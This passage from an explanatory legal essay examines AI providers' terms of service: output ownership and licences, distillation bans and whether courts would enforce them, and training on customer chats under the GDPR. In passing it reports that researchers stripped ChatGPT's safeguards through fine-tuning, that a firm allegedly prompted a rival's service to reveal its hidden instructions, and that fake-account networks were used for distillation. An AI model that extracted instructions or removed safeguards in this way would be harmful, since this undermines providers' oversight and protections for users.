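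Most of these clauses seem to leave copyright's ordinary rules in place. The writing tool Jasper, for instance, claims "no ownership rights" over its customers' property. A few providers expressly assign their rights to the user, usually with a qualification like OpenAI's. If a contract doesn't address ownership, the ordinary rules apply anyway. A user who contributed enough to be an author would own that contribution, and the provider would keep any right the law gave it.

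Edwards and colleagues found in early 2023 that almost all of the 13 services they studied already assigned output to users. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright and Generative AI*, a blog post on that study, calls this a "Faustian bargain" because users also took on the risk that the output infringed someone else's copyright. The post plausibly suggests that providers assign ownership to users because they earn their money from subscriptions and access fees and have little need to own the output.

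Some providers grant ownership of outputs only to paying users. The image generator Leonardo's terms, which Newman and Sawicki collected in early 2025, gave paying users all intellectual property rights in what they made. When a free user made something, the terms gave those rights to Leonardo from the moment of creation, and the user assigned to Leonardo any rights it did not already own.

If a picture has no human author, Leonardo's clause cannot give the company a copyright to enforce against third parties. The clause matters more when a free user contributes something creative on the platform, because it would then transfer that user's copyright to the company. For a designer who plans to do serious work there, upgrading could be a cheap way to avoid that transfer.

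The terms of the music generator Suno and two other services, AI Studios and Yodayo, were less clear. They made paying users the owners of output and gave free users a licence. But they described the services' own interest in output as only a licence, so they did not establish who owned what free users made.

### Owning an output without controlling it

A copyright owner can normally stop others from using the work, but users of AI services often give up part of that control in their contract with the provider. Newman and Sawicki found that 54 of the 86 contracts (62.8%) give the provider a *non-exclusive licence* over output, which lets the provider use the work while the user still owns it and can license it to others. Only four contracts claim ownership for the provider in all cases. Five disclaim any interest, 22 don't address the provider's position, and Leonardo's terms depend on the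 plan.

A provider needs some permission to store an output and show it to the user, but many of the 54 licences go much further. Only the one from the coding assistant Tabnine is limited to serving the customer who made the output. Half also allow the provider to use the output to serve other customers, 19 allow use for any business activity, and seven have no stated limit. Thirty-nine include the right to display the output publicly.

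Midjourney, another image generator, takes a permanent and irrevocable licence over what users submit and what they make, which it can sublicense to others. If the bakery's designer had used Midjourney, Midjourney could in principle have licensed the rival to use the logo, even if her work on the platform had given her copyright in it. The licence would not cover edits she made later in her own drawing software unless she uploaded them to Midjourney.

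OpenAI's business agreement is much narrower. It allows OpenAI to use customers' content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to more. For a customer that wants to keep its output to itself, this limit therefore matters at least as much as the ownership clause.

By contrast, users of the video generator InVideo do not own their output, but they have a permanent worldwide licence to adapt it, sell it and license it to others, according to Newman and Sawicki. That may be enough for someone who only wants to post advertisements. But if a competitor copies one, the holder of a non-exclusive licence generally cannot sue for infringement. Users who own their output must still follow the provider's other rules, such as OpenAI's ban on training competing models.

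### Are the terms remaking copyright?

Nancy Kim, a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, points out in *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright* that Congress allowed copyright owners to transfer their rights by agreement before courts began enforcing unread online terms, which it presumably did not foresee. A company can now change the rights of an enormous number of people with one document. Kim, like Kessler before her, calls this private legislation. She thinks it undermines copyright's purpose of giving creators an economic incentive and is likely to affect innovation and competition.

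Leonardo's free plan is a good example of her concern. In the United States, transferring copyright ownership requires a signed document, which might make people stop and think. Courts have held that online terms can meet this requirement, although Newman and Sawicki note that a leading copyright treatise criticises those decisions. Someone could therefore transfer their copyright by accepting sign-up terms they haven't read.

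Most providers in the survey leave ownership where copyright law would put it, and very few try to take it. Newman and Sawicki had worried that providers would claim users' copyrights in output wholesale, and they count the result as good news. Providers have therefore mostly not used the power over ownership that Kim describes.

The reply is much weaker for licences. Without written terms, a court would probably infer permission to do what the user asked for, but would be unlikely to infer permission to use the result for any business purpose forever. The provider gets that broader right from the contract. The user loses little by granting it when the output has no copyright, because anyone may copy the output anyway. Henderson and Lemley raise a related doubt about providers' own claims in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, questioning whether there is "even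 anything to be licensed". Users who put the most creative work into what they make on the service therefore give up the most under a broad licence, and they are the people copyright is meant to encourage.

Newman and Sawicki object to providers using fine print to decide who owns AI output before courts and Congress have worked through the question. They take no position on who should own it. They expect some providers to rewrite their terms if AI output becomes commercially valuable on a large scale. A provider could not easily take back copyright it had already assigned, so users would be most at risk of losing rights to work they had not yet made.

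## Limits on how outputs and models may be used

Under OpenAI's terms, users own what ChatGPT writes for them but may not use it to train a competing model. Other providers also restrict competition, ban harmful uses such as fraud, and require users to take steps such as checking outputs for accuracy. A court may treat these limits very differently from one another, even within the same contract.

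### What the terms forbid and require

Bans on harmful uses are similar across AI providers. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley compared policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. All four banned illegal activity, abuse, invasions of privacy and deceptive impersonation. The paper cites only OpenAI and Anthropic for bans on political campaigning and academic dishonesty.

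Providers also train their models to refuse some forbidden requests, but the refusals don't match the terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where the terms restricted such advice. They also cite researchers who removed ChatGPT's safeguards for less than a dollar using OpenAI's own customisation tool.

The duty to check outputs is vaguer. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, made customers solely responsible for evaluating whether an output was accurate and suitable, with human review "as appropriate". In the six consumer services that Pandit and colleagues studied, users were responsible for outputs, but no provider explained how to meet that responsibility. A provider is unlikely to sue a customer for failing to check an answer, and the duty is more useful to the provider as a defence if the customer later complains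 that the answer was wrong.

Bans on building competing models mainly target *distillation*, in which a developer sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Meta's Llama model on answers from ChatGPT to make Alpaca, a much smaller model with output similar to ChatGPT's. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

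Of the six services Pandit and colleagues surveyed, only DeepSeek let users train models on outputs. The wording of training restrictions varies considerably between providers, as these versions show.

| Terms | What the user may not do | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, business | Develop competing models with output, apart from private classifiers and customised versions of OpenAI's models | Business Terms, replaced in May 2025 |
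| Anthropic, consumer | Develop competing products or services, including by training models | May 2024 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Create, train or improve any other AI service | July 2024 |
| Meta's Llama 2 | Improve any other large language model | July 2023 |

A shop that used ChatGPT's answers to train a private model for sorting customer emails would have complied with OpenAI's wording but might have breached Microsoft's, even though it had no plans to compete with Microsoft. Meta lifted its ban on such training for Llama 3.1 in 2024, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

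### Would a court enforce the limits?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these restrictions would survive a lawsuit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Providers probably have no copyright in a model's outputs or its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.
2. Without copyright, they have to rely on contract.
3. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it.
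4. Federal copyright law may override the contract anyway.
5. A provider that proved a breach would still find it hard to prove its losses.

The copyright point is fairly strong, because purely AI-generated output has no human author. Henderson and Lemley think a similar problem applies to model weights, because developers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. Weights are also functional, and American copyright does not protect a process or method of operation.

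Copying a program's compiled code, a string of ones and zeros, can infringe copyright even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled code because a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Whether copyright protects the weights hardly matters in a distillation dispute. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the distiller sees only the model's answers and never obtains the weights or source code.

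Providers may not have to rely on contract alone, since they might also be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may access information do not break that law merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose, so an ordinary breach of the terms does not violate the Act. But Sokhansanj thinks the Act could apply if a provider cuts off a distiller who then returns with false accounts or somebody else's credentials.

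Trade secret law looks less promising because it allows reverse engineering, and anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database. A provider facing a network of fake accounts may therefore have a claim beyond contract, but it would concern how the distiller gained access rather than the training.

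Contracts generally bind only those who agree to them, so a provider's terms may not bind others who reuse published outputs. Suppose a student posts thousands of ChatGPT answers online, and a start-up that never agreed to OpenAI's terms trains a model on them. OpenAI might have a claim against the student, but Henderson and Lemley note that providers generally let users share their outputs.

This is a smaller problem when a competitor accesses the model directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Anyone who accepted Anthropic's terms to open an account would have trouble claiming they were not a party to them. But the same announcement describes laboratories buying access from commercial resellers. If a reseller opened the accounts, Anthropic would have to show that the laboratory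 was also bound by the terms or was responsible for the reseller's breach.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal law can displace it, which lawyers call *preemption*. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether the state claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

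*Genius v. Google* (2022) is the closest precedent that Henderson and Lemley found for distillation. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It did not own the lyrics, but it accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. An AI provider enforcing a ban on training with its outputs would also be trying to control the copying of text it does not own.

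Federal law can also displace a state claim that obstructs its purposes, even if the two rights are not equivalent. A California federal judge, William Alsup, relied on this *conflict preemption* in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about the scraping of public posts from X. He gave three reasons for rejecting X's claims:

- X was trying to exclude others from posts that belonged to its users.
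- Its terms would have left no room for fair use, the copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying.
- It wanted control over material that Congress had left free for anyone to use.

All three reasons apply quite well to a provider that disclaims ownership of its model's outputs, defends its own training as fair use and forbids others to train on those outputs.

The main authority on the other side is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced a standard-form ban on commercial use of a database. It held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because agreement is an extra element. Many courts follow *ProCD*. In 2017 the legal scholar Guy Rub counted five federal appeals courts that did, but Henderson and Lemley, who quote his count, think the Ninth Circuit may since have moved away from it.

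A provider could also argue that the Copyright Act does not displace its state-law claims over machine-written text. The Act's express rule displaces such claims only over the kinds of work that copyright covers, and as of 2025 no court had decided whether machine-written text is among them. Henderson and Lemley expect that it is, because the rule already reaches facts and other unprotected material in written works.

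The preemption argument is credible, but its success depends heavily on where the case is heard and how the contract was made. Alsup stressed that the case involved mass standard terms rather than a bargain between two sophisticated companies. A training ban negotiated by a large business would therefore be easier to defend than one on a sign-up page.

Courts are also more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans on competition. A rule against impersonating someone protects that person, and a court could reasonably find that it isn't a substitute for copyright. Henderson and Lemley accept this for narrow, specific rules, but expect vague rules and those closely tied to copying to be harder to enforce.

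### Proving what a breach cost

A provider that overcame these obstacles would still have to prove its loss. If a rival paid for every query, the provider earned money from the breach. It would need to show what it lost when the rival launched a product, and how much of that product's success came from the copied answers.

Anthropic's figures suggest how hard this could be. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, as Sokhansanj points out, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a competitor gained.

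A provider could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, instead of money. OpenAI's old Business Terms allowed it to go to court over unauthorised use by exempting those claims from compulsory arbitration. They also removed the usual bar on claims for lost profits when a customer broke the use restrictions. Total damages were still capped at one year's fees, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. A customer who deliberately distilled a model would probably have met that exception, but OpenAI would still have had to prove the lost profits.

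### Have providers sued?

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model creator had sought damages or an injunction to enforce these terms. That may no longer be true of the whole industry. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also alleged breach of contract, computer fraud and unfair competition.

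OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into its service and then prompting it to reveal its hidden instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). In June 2025 it brought similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health. The first two ended without a judgment:

- **Pathway:** Doximity bought the company, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October so that it could pursue the allegations against Doximity, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported.
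- **Veracity:** the parties reached a settlement at the end of October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).
- **Doximity:** the company asked the court to dismiss the case and accused OpenEvidence of using lawsuits to stifle competition. The parties were still fighting in November 2025, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

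These cases show that an AI company will sometimes sue a rival over its terms, but they offer little evidence on whether a training ban is enforceable. They concern hidden instructions and allegedly false credentials, and none of the reported outcomes decides the contract claim. xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair does not test a training ban either, because it concerned where she sued.

The largest distillation disputes seem to have stayed out of court. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It responded by announcing better detection, tighter account checks, technical countermeasures and information sharing with other companies and the authorities, but it did not announce a lawsuit.

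Four months later, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the alleged total at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is largely right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the allegation about fake accounts.

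Providers have their own reasons to avoid a test case. Several train on material scraped from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are enforceable could hurt them. A judge might also have little sympathy for them. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Even a provider that won against a company in China might struggle to collect damages.

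### Cutting off access

Providers can enforce usage limits without going to court because they control the service. All six providers in the survey by Pandit and colleagues could suspend users who broke the rules or terminate their access, and none explained which breaches would lead to which penalty. Claude's terms also allowed Anthropic to degrade the service, without specifying what that meant.

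During the 2024 presidential campaign, a developer used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated the candidate Dean Phillips. Henderson and Lemley report that OpenAI banned the developer's account under its usage policies. OpenAI did not need to show that its rule against such bots was an enforceable contract term, or that the bot had caused it any loss.

A ban is much less effective against someone who can open another account. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

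Cutting off access doesn't work once a company has released a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unauthorised copies of an early Llama model, then gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

### The cost to research and competition

Restrictions that a court might refuse to enforce can still deter people who want to follow the rules. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers over unwelcome findings, claiming the work was forbidden distillation. Meta's Llama 3.2 policy banned deliberate attempts to get around safety measures, with no exception for good-faith testing. Midjourney once had a clause threatening to recover its costs from users who knowingly infringed copyright, while researchers were testing whether its images infringed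 copyright. It removed the clause after the researchers objected.

A customer may have to give up building a rival product to use the service, which raises a competition problem. American law usually lets a company choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it will deal only with customers who agree not to compete. California voids most non-compete agreements, and states that allow them generally require limits on time and territory, but the AI clauses that Henderson and Lemley examined have neither.

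Training bans also favour companies that already have strong models. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and testified that AI companies generally do this to each other. A start-up that obeys the terms is therefore at a disadvantage against competitors that don't.

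Anthropic defends its restrictions on safety as well as commercial grounds. It argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Losing those safeguards would be serious, but Sokhansanj argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, and wants a government study before Congress adopts stronger measures.

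Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Legislation goes through a public process, whereas companies write their terms alone and enforce them when it suits them. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition well before bans on harmful use. But they acknowledge that the First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning much hate speech and disinformation, while a private company can refuse to let its model produce either.

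A statute could also protect the providers. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Sokhansanj warns that if the law treats distillation itself as theft, providers could gain something close to a property right in outputs. He would have the law target fake accounts and evasion of access limits instead. That seems better, because it addresses the conduct Anthropic complains about without stopping a researcher from learning from a model's answers.

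### When the customer refuses the terms

Most customers cannot bargain over a usage policy, but the US Department of Defense could. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a security threat. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

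According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

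The government has good reason to worry about its army relying on a model that the supplier could change or withdraw during an operation. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, which is that voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. Henderson and Lemley make a similar argument about terms in general.

But the government could have met both concerns by buying from another company. Anthropic's case is strongest against being officially labeled a security risk, because that label can damage a company's business well beyond the contract under dispute. If the California court was right about the motive, the government also punished Anthropic for defending its limits in public.

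The dispute exposes a weakness in safety rules that depend on contract. Anthropic's limits could bind the Pentagon only if the Pentagon agreed to them. Anthropic can enforce its policy against ordinary users because it controls its own model, but in this dispute that control became a reason to treat the company as a threat. Even if the Pentagon had signed a promise, it would have covered only Claude. If Congress restricted autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by statute, the Pentagon could not avoid the restrictions by changing suppliers.

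## Whether customer data may train shared models

The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, but most customers have more reason to ask what the provider may do with their data. Providers improve their models partly by training them on real conversations, and all customers then use the improved model. The terms usually determine whether a provider may use a particular customer's chats for training. But some of what people paste into chatbots is material they have no right to share.

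### One upload, three permissions

Suppose a freelance consultant in Dublin pastes a report she wrote into her free ChatGPT account and asks for a summary. The report discusses her client's secret plan to close a factory and mentions that the factory's manager has cancer. If OpenAI wants to train a model on the report, her authorship, the client's secret and the manager's diagnosis each raise a different legal question.

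| Part of the report | Permission at stake | Can the consultant give it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own wording | Copyright licence | Yes, unless her client owns the copyright |
| The closure plan | Release from confidentiality | Only if the client agrees |
| The manager's illness | Lawful basis for using personal data, with stricter rules for health | No |

Copyright protects the way she wrote the report, not the facts in it, so a licence over her text does not affect the secrecy of the closure plan or the privacy of the manager, who may not even know the report exists. She owes her duty of confidentiality to the client, who has no contract with OpenAI and has not released her from that duty.

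Users may submit material that belongs to others, and providers deal with this mainly by making users promise that they have the necessary rights. In OpenAI's American consumer terms, the user warrants having "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed to provide Input". Newman and Sawicki found promises about copyright in 72 of their 86 contracts. Of those 72, 76.4% require users to promise that they own or have a licence to what they submit, and 88.9% require them to promise that they may pass on rights in it. Newman and Sawicki regard such promises as attempts to shift liability to users, few of whom know they are making them.

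A promise of this kind can't create a permission that the user never had, but it lets the provider hold the user responsible. If the consultant made it, she would breach her contracts with both OpenAI and the client. The client and the manager would keep whatever rights they had before.

### How far the input licences reach

A chatbot has to copy what a user submits to answer it, so the provider needs some copyright permission. Most everyday prompts are too slight for copyright to protect, but it can protect essays, photographs and songs. Newman and Sawicki found that 73 of the 86 contracts (84.9%) give the provider a non-exclusive licence over inputs. Another 12 contain no express permission. The remaining one, for a product called Chatbot App, could be read as claiming ownership of what users submit, although its drafters probably meant suggestions about the product.

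Of the 73 licences, 6.8% let the provider use material only to serve the user who submitted it. The largest group, 47.9%, also lets the provider use it to serve other users. Another 30.1% allow any business use, and 13.7% set no limit.

A licence to serve other users seems broad enough to cover training a shared model, so at least 67 of the 73 probably permit such training as far as the user's own copyright is concerned. These figures do not measure how many providers train on their customers' data, because a company can hold a broad licence and never use it.

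Many of the licences are also irrevocable (52.1%) or perpetual (45.2%), and 71.2% let the provider pass its rights to others in some way. Nearly three-quarters include a right to display the user's material, which isn't necessary for a private exchange between one person and a chatbot.

Paying users sometimes grant a narrower licence. The video editor Veed may use material from free users for any business purpose, but may use material from paying users only to provide its service to them and to others, which still leaves room for training. Luma, another service in the survey, may use, host and store paying users' material only as reasonably necessary for certain broadly described purposes.

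### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Five of the six consumer chatbots that Pandit and colleagues examined had terms expressly allowing the provider to train on inputs and outputs. Google's terms for Gemini did not expressly mention such training. The only control users had over training, where they had any, was an opt-out. All six providers also reserved the right to use chats for purposes beyond the service and training, such as research and analytics, and to share them with third parties. Only Mistral listed those third parties in detail. Microsoft was the only provider to indicate that it might use chats for advertising, in its terms for Copilot.

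OpenAI's opt-out is narrower than its licence. The company may use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, but the opt-out covers only model training. On that wording, a user who opts out still lets OpenAI study her chats to improve the product in other ways. European users have better terms than Americans on warranties and courts, but apparently not on this use of their content, since OpenAI's European terms contain nearly the same permission.

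Business customers get very different treatment.

| Contract | May the provider train on chats? | Main qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may use feedback without restriction |
| OpenAI, business | No | The customer can agree to wider use |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Feedback and chats flagged for safety, even if it is off |
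| Anthropic, business | No | The customer can switch on a data-sharing programme |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." They also treat everything the customer submits or receives as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic can change these terms on 30 days' notice, but the changes "will not apply retroactively", so a later version should not allow training on material that a customer has already submitted. The training ban is not among the clauses that expressly continue after a customer leaves, but the confidentiality clause is, and it would probably still prevent training because it restricts how Anthropic may use the material.

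Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business customer can give up this protection by enabling "Development Partner Mode", which allows Anthropic to train on what the customer submits. The employer makes this decision on behalf of the employees who type the prompts. The terms make the employer responsible for giving staff any notices and obtaining any consents that the law requires.

A business account would have solved the training problem, but the consultant would still have disclosed her client's secret to an outside company, which her contract with the client might forbid even if the company keeps it confidential. She would also still be responsible for disclosing the manager's illness. Under business terms, a provider generally acts as a *data processor*, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf, and the customer must make sure that the use is lawful. OpenAI's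 former Business Terms required customers to give privacy notices and obtain any necessary consents. They also banned customers from submitting health information protected by American law unless they had signed a separate healthcare agreement.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Claude was an exception among consumer chatbots. An earlier version of Anthropic's privacy policy ruled out training on chats unless the company's safety systems had flagged the conversation, the user had reported it (for example by giving feedback), or the user had opted in.

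In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train models on their data, including data from its programming tool, Claude Code, when used through those accounts. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users would see a pop-up. The new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted them. Everyone else had until 28 September to decide, a deadline that Anthropic later moved to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

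Users who allowed training also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who refused. The change applied only to new or resumed chats. Asking one more question in an old chat brought that chat under the new rules, and the announcement did not distinguish between its old and new messages.

Anthropic kept two of its old exceptions. Even if a user has refused training, the company may still use conversations that its safety systems flag and conversations on which she gives feedback. Pandit and colleagues found that pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button was enough to trigger the feedback exception, and that the user had no control over what followed. Of the six services they studied, only Claude's terms expressly allowed training after an opt-out. A user who presses thumbs-down because Claude mishandled a sensitive document may therefore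 make that conversation available for training, even though she opted out.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now train on chats unless users disabled the setting. Anthropic presented it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are fair. Users had to respond, which an ordinary opt-out does not require, but on Wheeler's account, those who accepted the new terms without changing the setting had allowed training.

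To keep their access, users had to choose whether to allow training. They could not ignore the notice and stay on the old terms. The choice was still free in one important sense, because they could refuse training and carry on using Claude. The announcement attached no penalty to refusing, and users who refused kept the shorter storage period. That is considerably better than a contract whose only alternative is to leave.

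The more serious doubt is whether people understood what they were accepting. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study of internet users in which 0.2% clicked through to a site's linked terms, so almost everyone will miss an opt-out that appears only there. Far more people must notice a pop-up, so the figure doesn't show how many Claude users refused. Anthropic didn't report that number in its announcement or its later log of privacy changes. Even a very low refusal rate would be ambiguous, because users might have been happy to help or might have wanted the pop-up to go away.

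### What European law requires beyond acceptance

In the EU, accepting a contract does not settle whether a company may use personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *lawful basis* for each use, and three of the possible bases matter most for training:

- **Consent** must be informed, specific and freely given. A line in the terms treating use of the service as agreement would not meet that standard.
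- **Contract** covers uses that are necessary to provide what the user asked for. Answering her question qualifies, but training next year's model on it is much harder to fit in.
- **Legitimate interests** require no agreement from anyone. The company has to show that it needs the data for a genuine purpose and that people's rights do not outweigh that purpose, and it has to let them object.

An opt-out fits most naturally with legitimate interests. Wheeler reports that Anthropic's revised policy relied on a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". That purpose is extremely broad, and a regulator could reasonably ask why private conversations are necessary to achieve it.

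This basis works poorly for the factory manager. He has a right to object, but he can't use it if he doesn't know that the consultant uploaded his diagnosis. A legitimate interest is also not enough by itself for health data. The GDPR prohibits using such data unless a specific exception applies, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned, and the consultant can't consent for the manager. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter out or obscure sensitive data. This should reduce the number of diagnoses that reach a model, but any that get through would still lack an exception.

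Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made the best-known attempt to enforce these rules against a chatbot. It opened an inquiry after the press reported a fault that occurred in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI committed to providing a new form that people in the EU could use to refuse to let their data be used for training.

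In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. Among other violations, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models before it began processing personal data. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a first-instance court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. It did not consider whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop*, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its EU base normally leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case. The court accepted that the Garante had opened the case lawfully,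 but held that it should then have transferred the file to Ireland.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended, and it had sent Ireland only those it considered continuing. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings national authorities together, said that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if nobody has made a final decision. The court also thought that under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine the violations before knowing which authority was entitled to investigate them.

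The legal scholars Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court explained how Italy lost its power but not how Ireland gained it. OpenAI had no recognised base in Ireland at the time of the conduct, so the Irish authority may be unable to punish it either. Their example is DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. On the court's reasoning, every pending case would fall if DeepSeek opened an office and had it recognised shortly before the first fine.

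This objection is serious, but the Rome court noted that other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. Whether a gap exists therefore depends partly on what the Irish authority does with them. If it decides that it can act on the earlier conduct, the judgment will have delayed enforcement for a long time but not prevented it.

In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* summed up the European record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count went out of date in July, when the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, lists inadequate privacy information, a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors, but nothing about training. The Garante's most lasting achievement on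 training may be the opt-out form it obtained in 2023 without collecting a fine.

### How long chats last and who can see them

A company may still store a user's conversations after she refuses to let it train on them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that a chat deleted by a consumer leaves its back-end systems within 30 days. But if automated systems flag a chat for breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It keeps data connected with feedback for five years. It may also keep any chat for as long as the law requires or to resolve a dispute, so a court or a lawsuit can extend the usual 30 days without the user doing anything.

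Business customers have a firmer promise of secrecy, but Anthropic's commercial terms still let it disclose a customer's confidential information if a court orders it to. Unless the law forbids it, Anthropic must promptly notify the customer and cooperate with its efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. That gives a company a chance to object before Anthropic hands over its chats. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no confidentiality clause, which the consultant should have considered before pasting in the closure plan.

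Some businesses negotiate *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not store their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's service-specific terms now allow it to designate particular models as "Covered Models" and, despite any earlier promise about retention, to retain and review what customers send to them for safety purposes. This applies even to customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where Anthropic otherwise has no access to their data. The clause does not mention training, and there are good safety reasons to monitor the most capable models. But a law firm that chose Claude because of zero retention would have to check, each time it switches to a new model, whether the promise still holds.

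If a provider broke its promise of confidentiality, the customer might recover little. The harm from a leaked secret is mostly lost future business, but Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the past year's fees. OpenAI's former Business Terms allowed claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, up to their usual cap.

### Why training is hard to undo

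A customer who changes her mind can stop future training on her data much more easily than she can reverse past training. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Software compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. Training on an enormous number of documents adjusts the same weights, so no single part of the finished model holds the customer's report for an engineer to find and delete.

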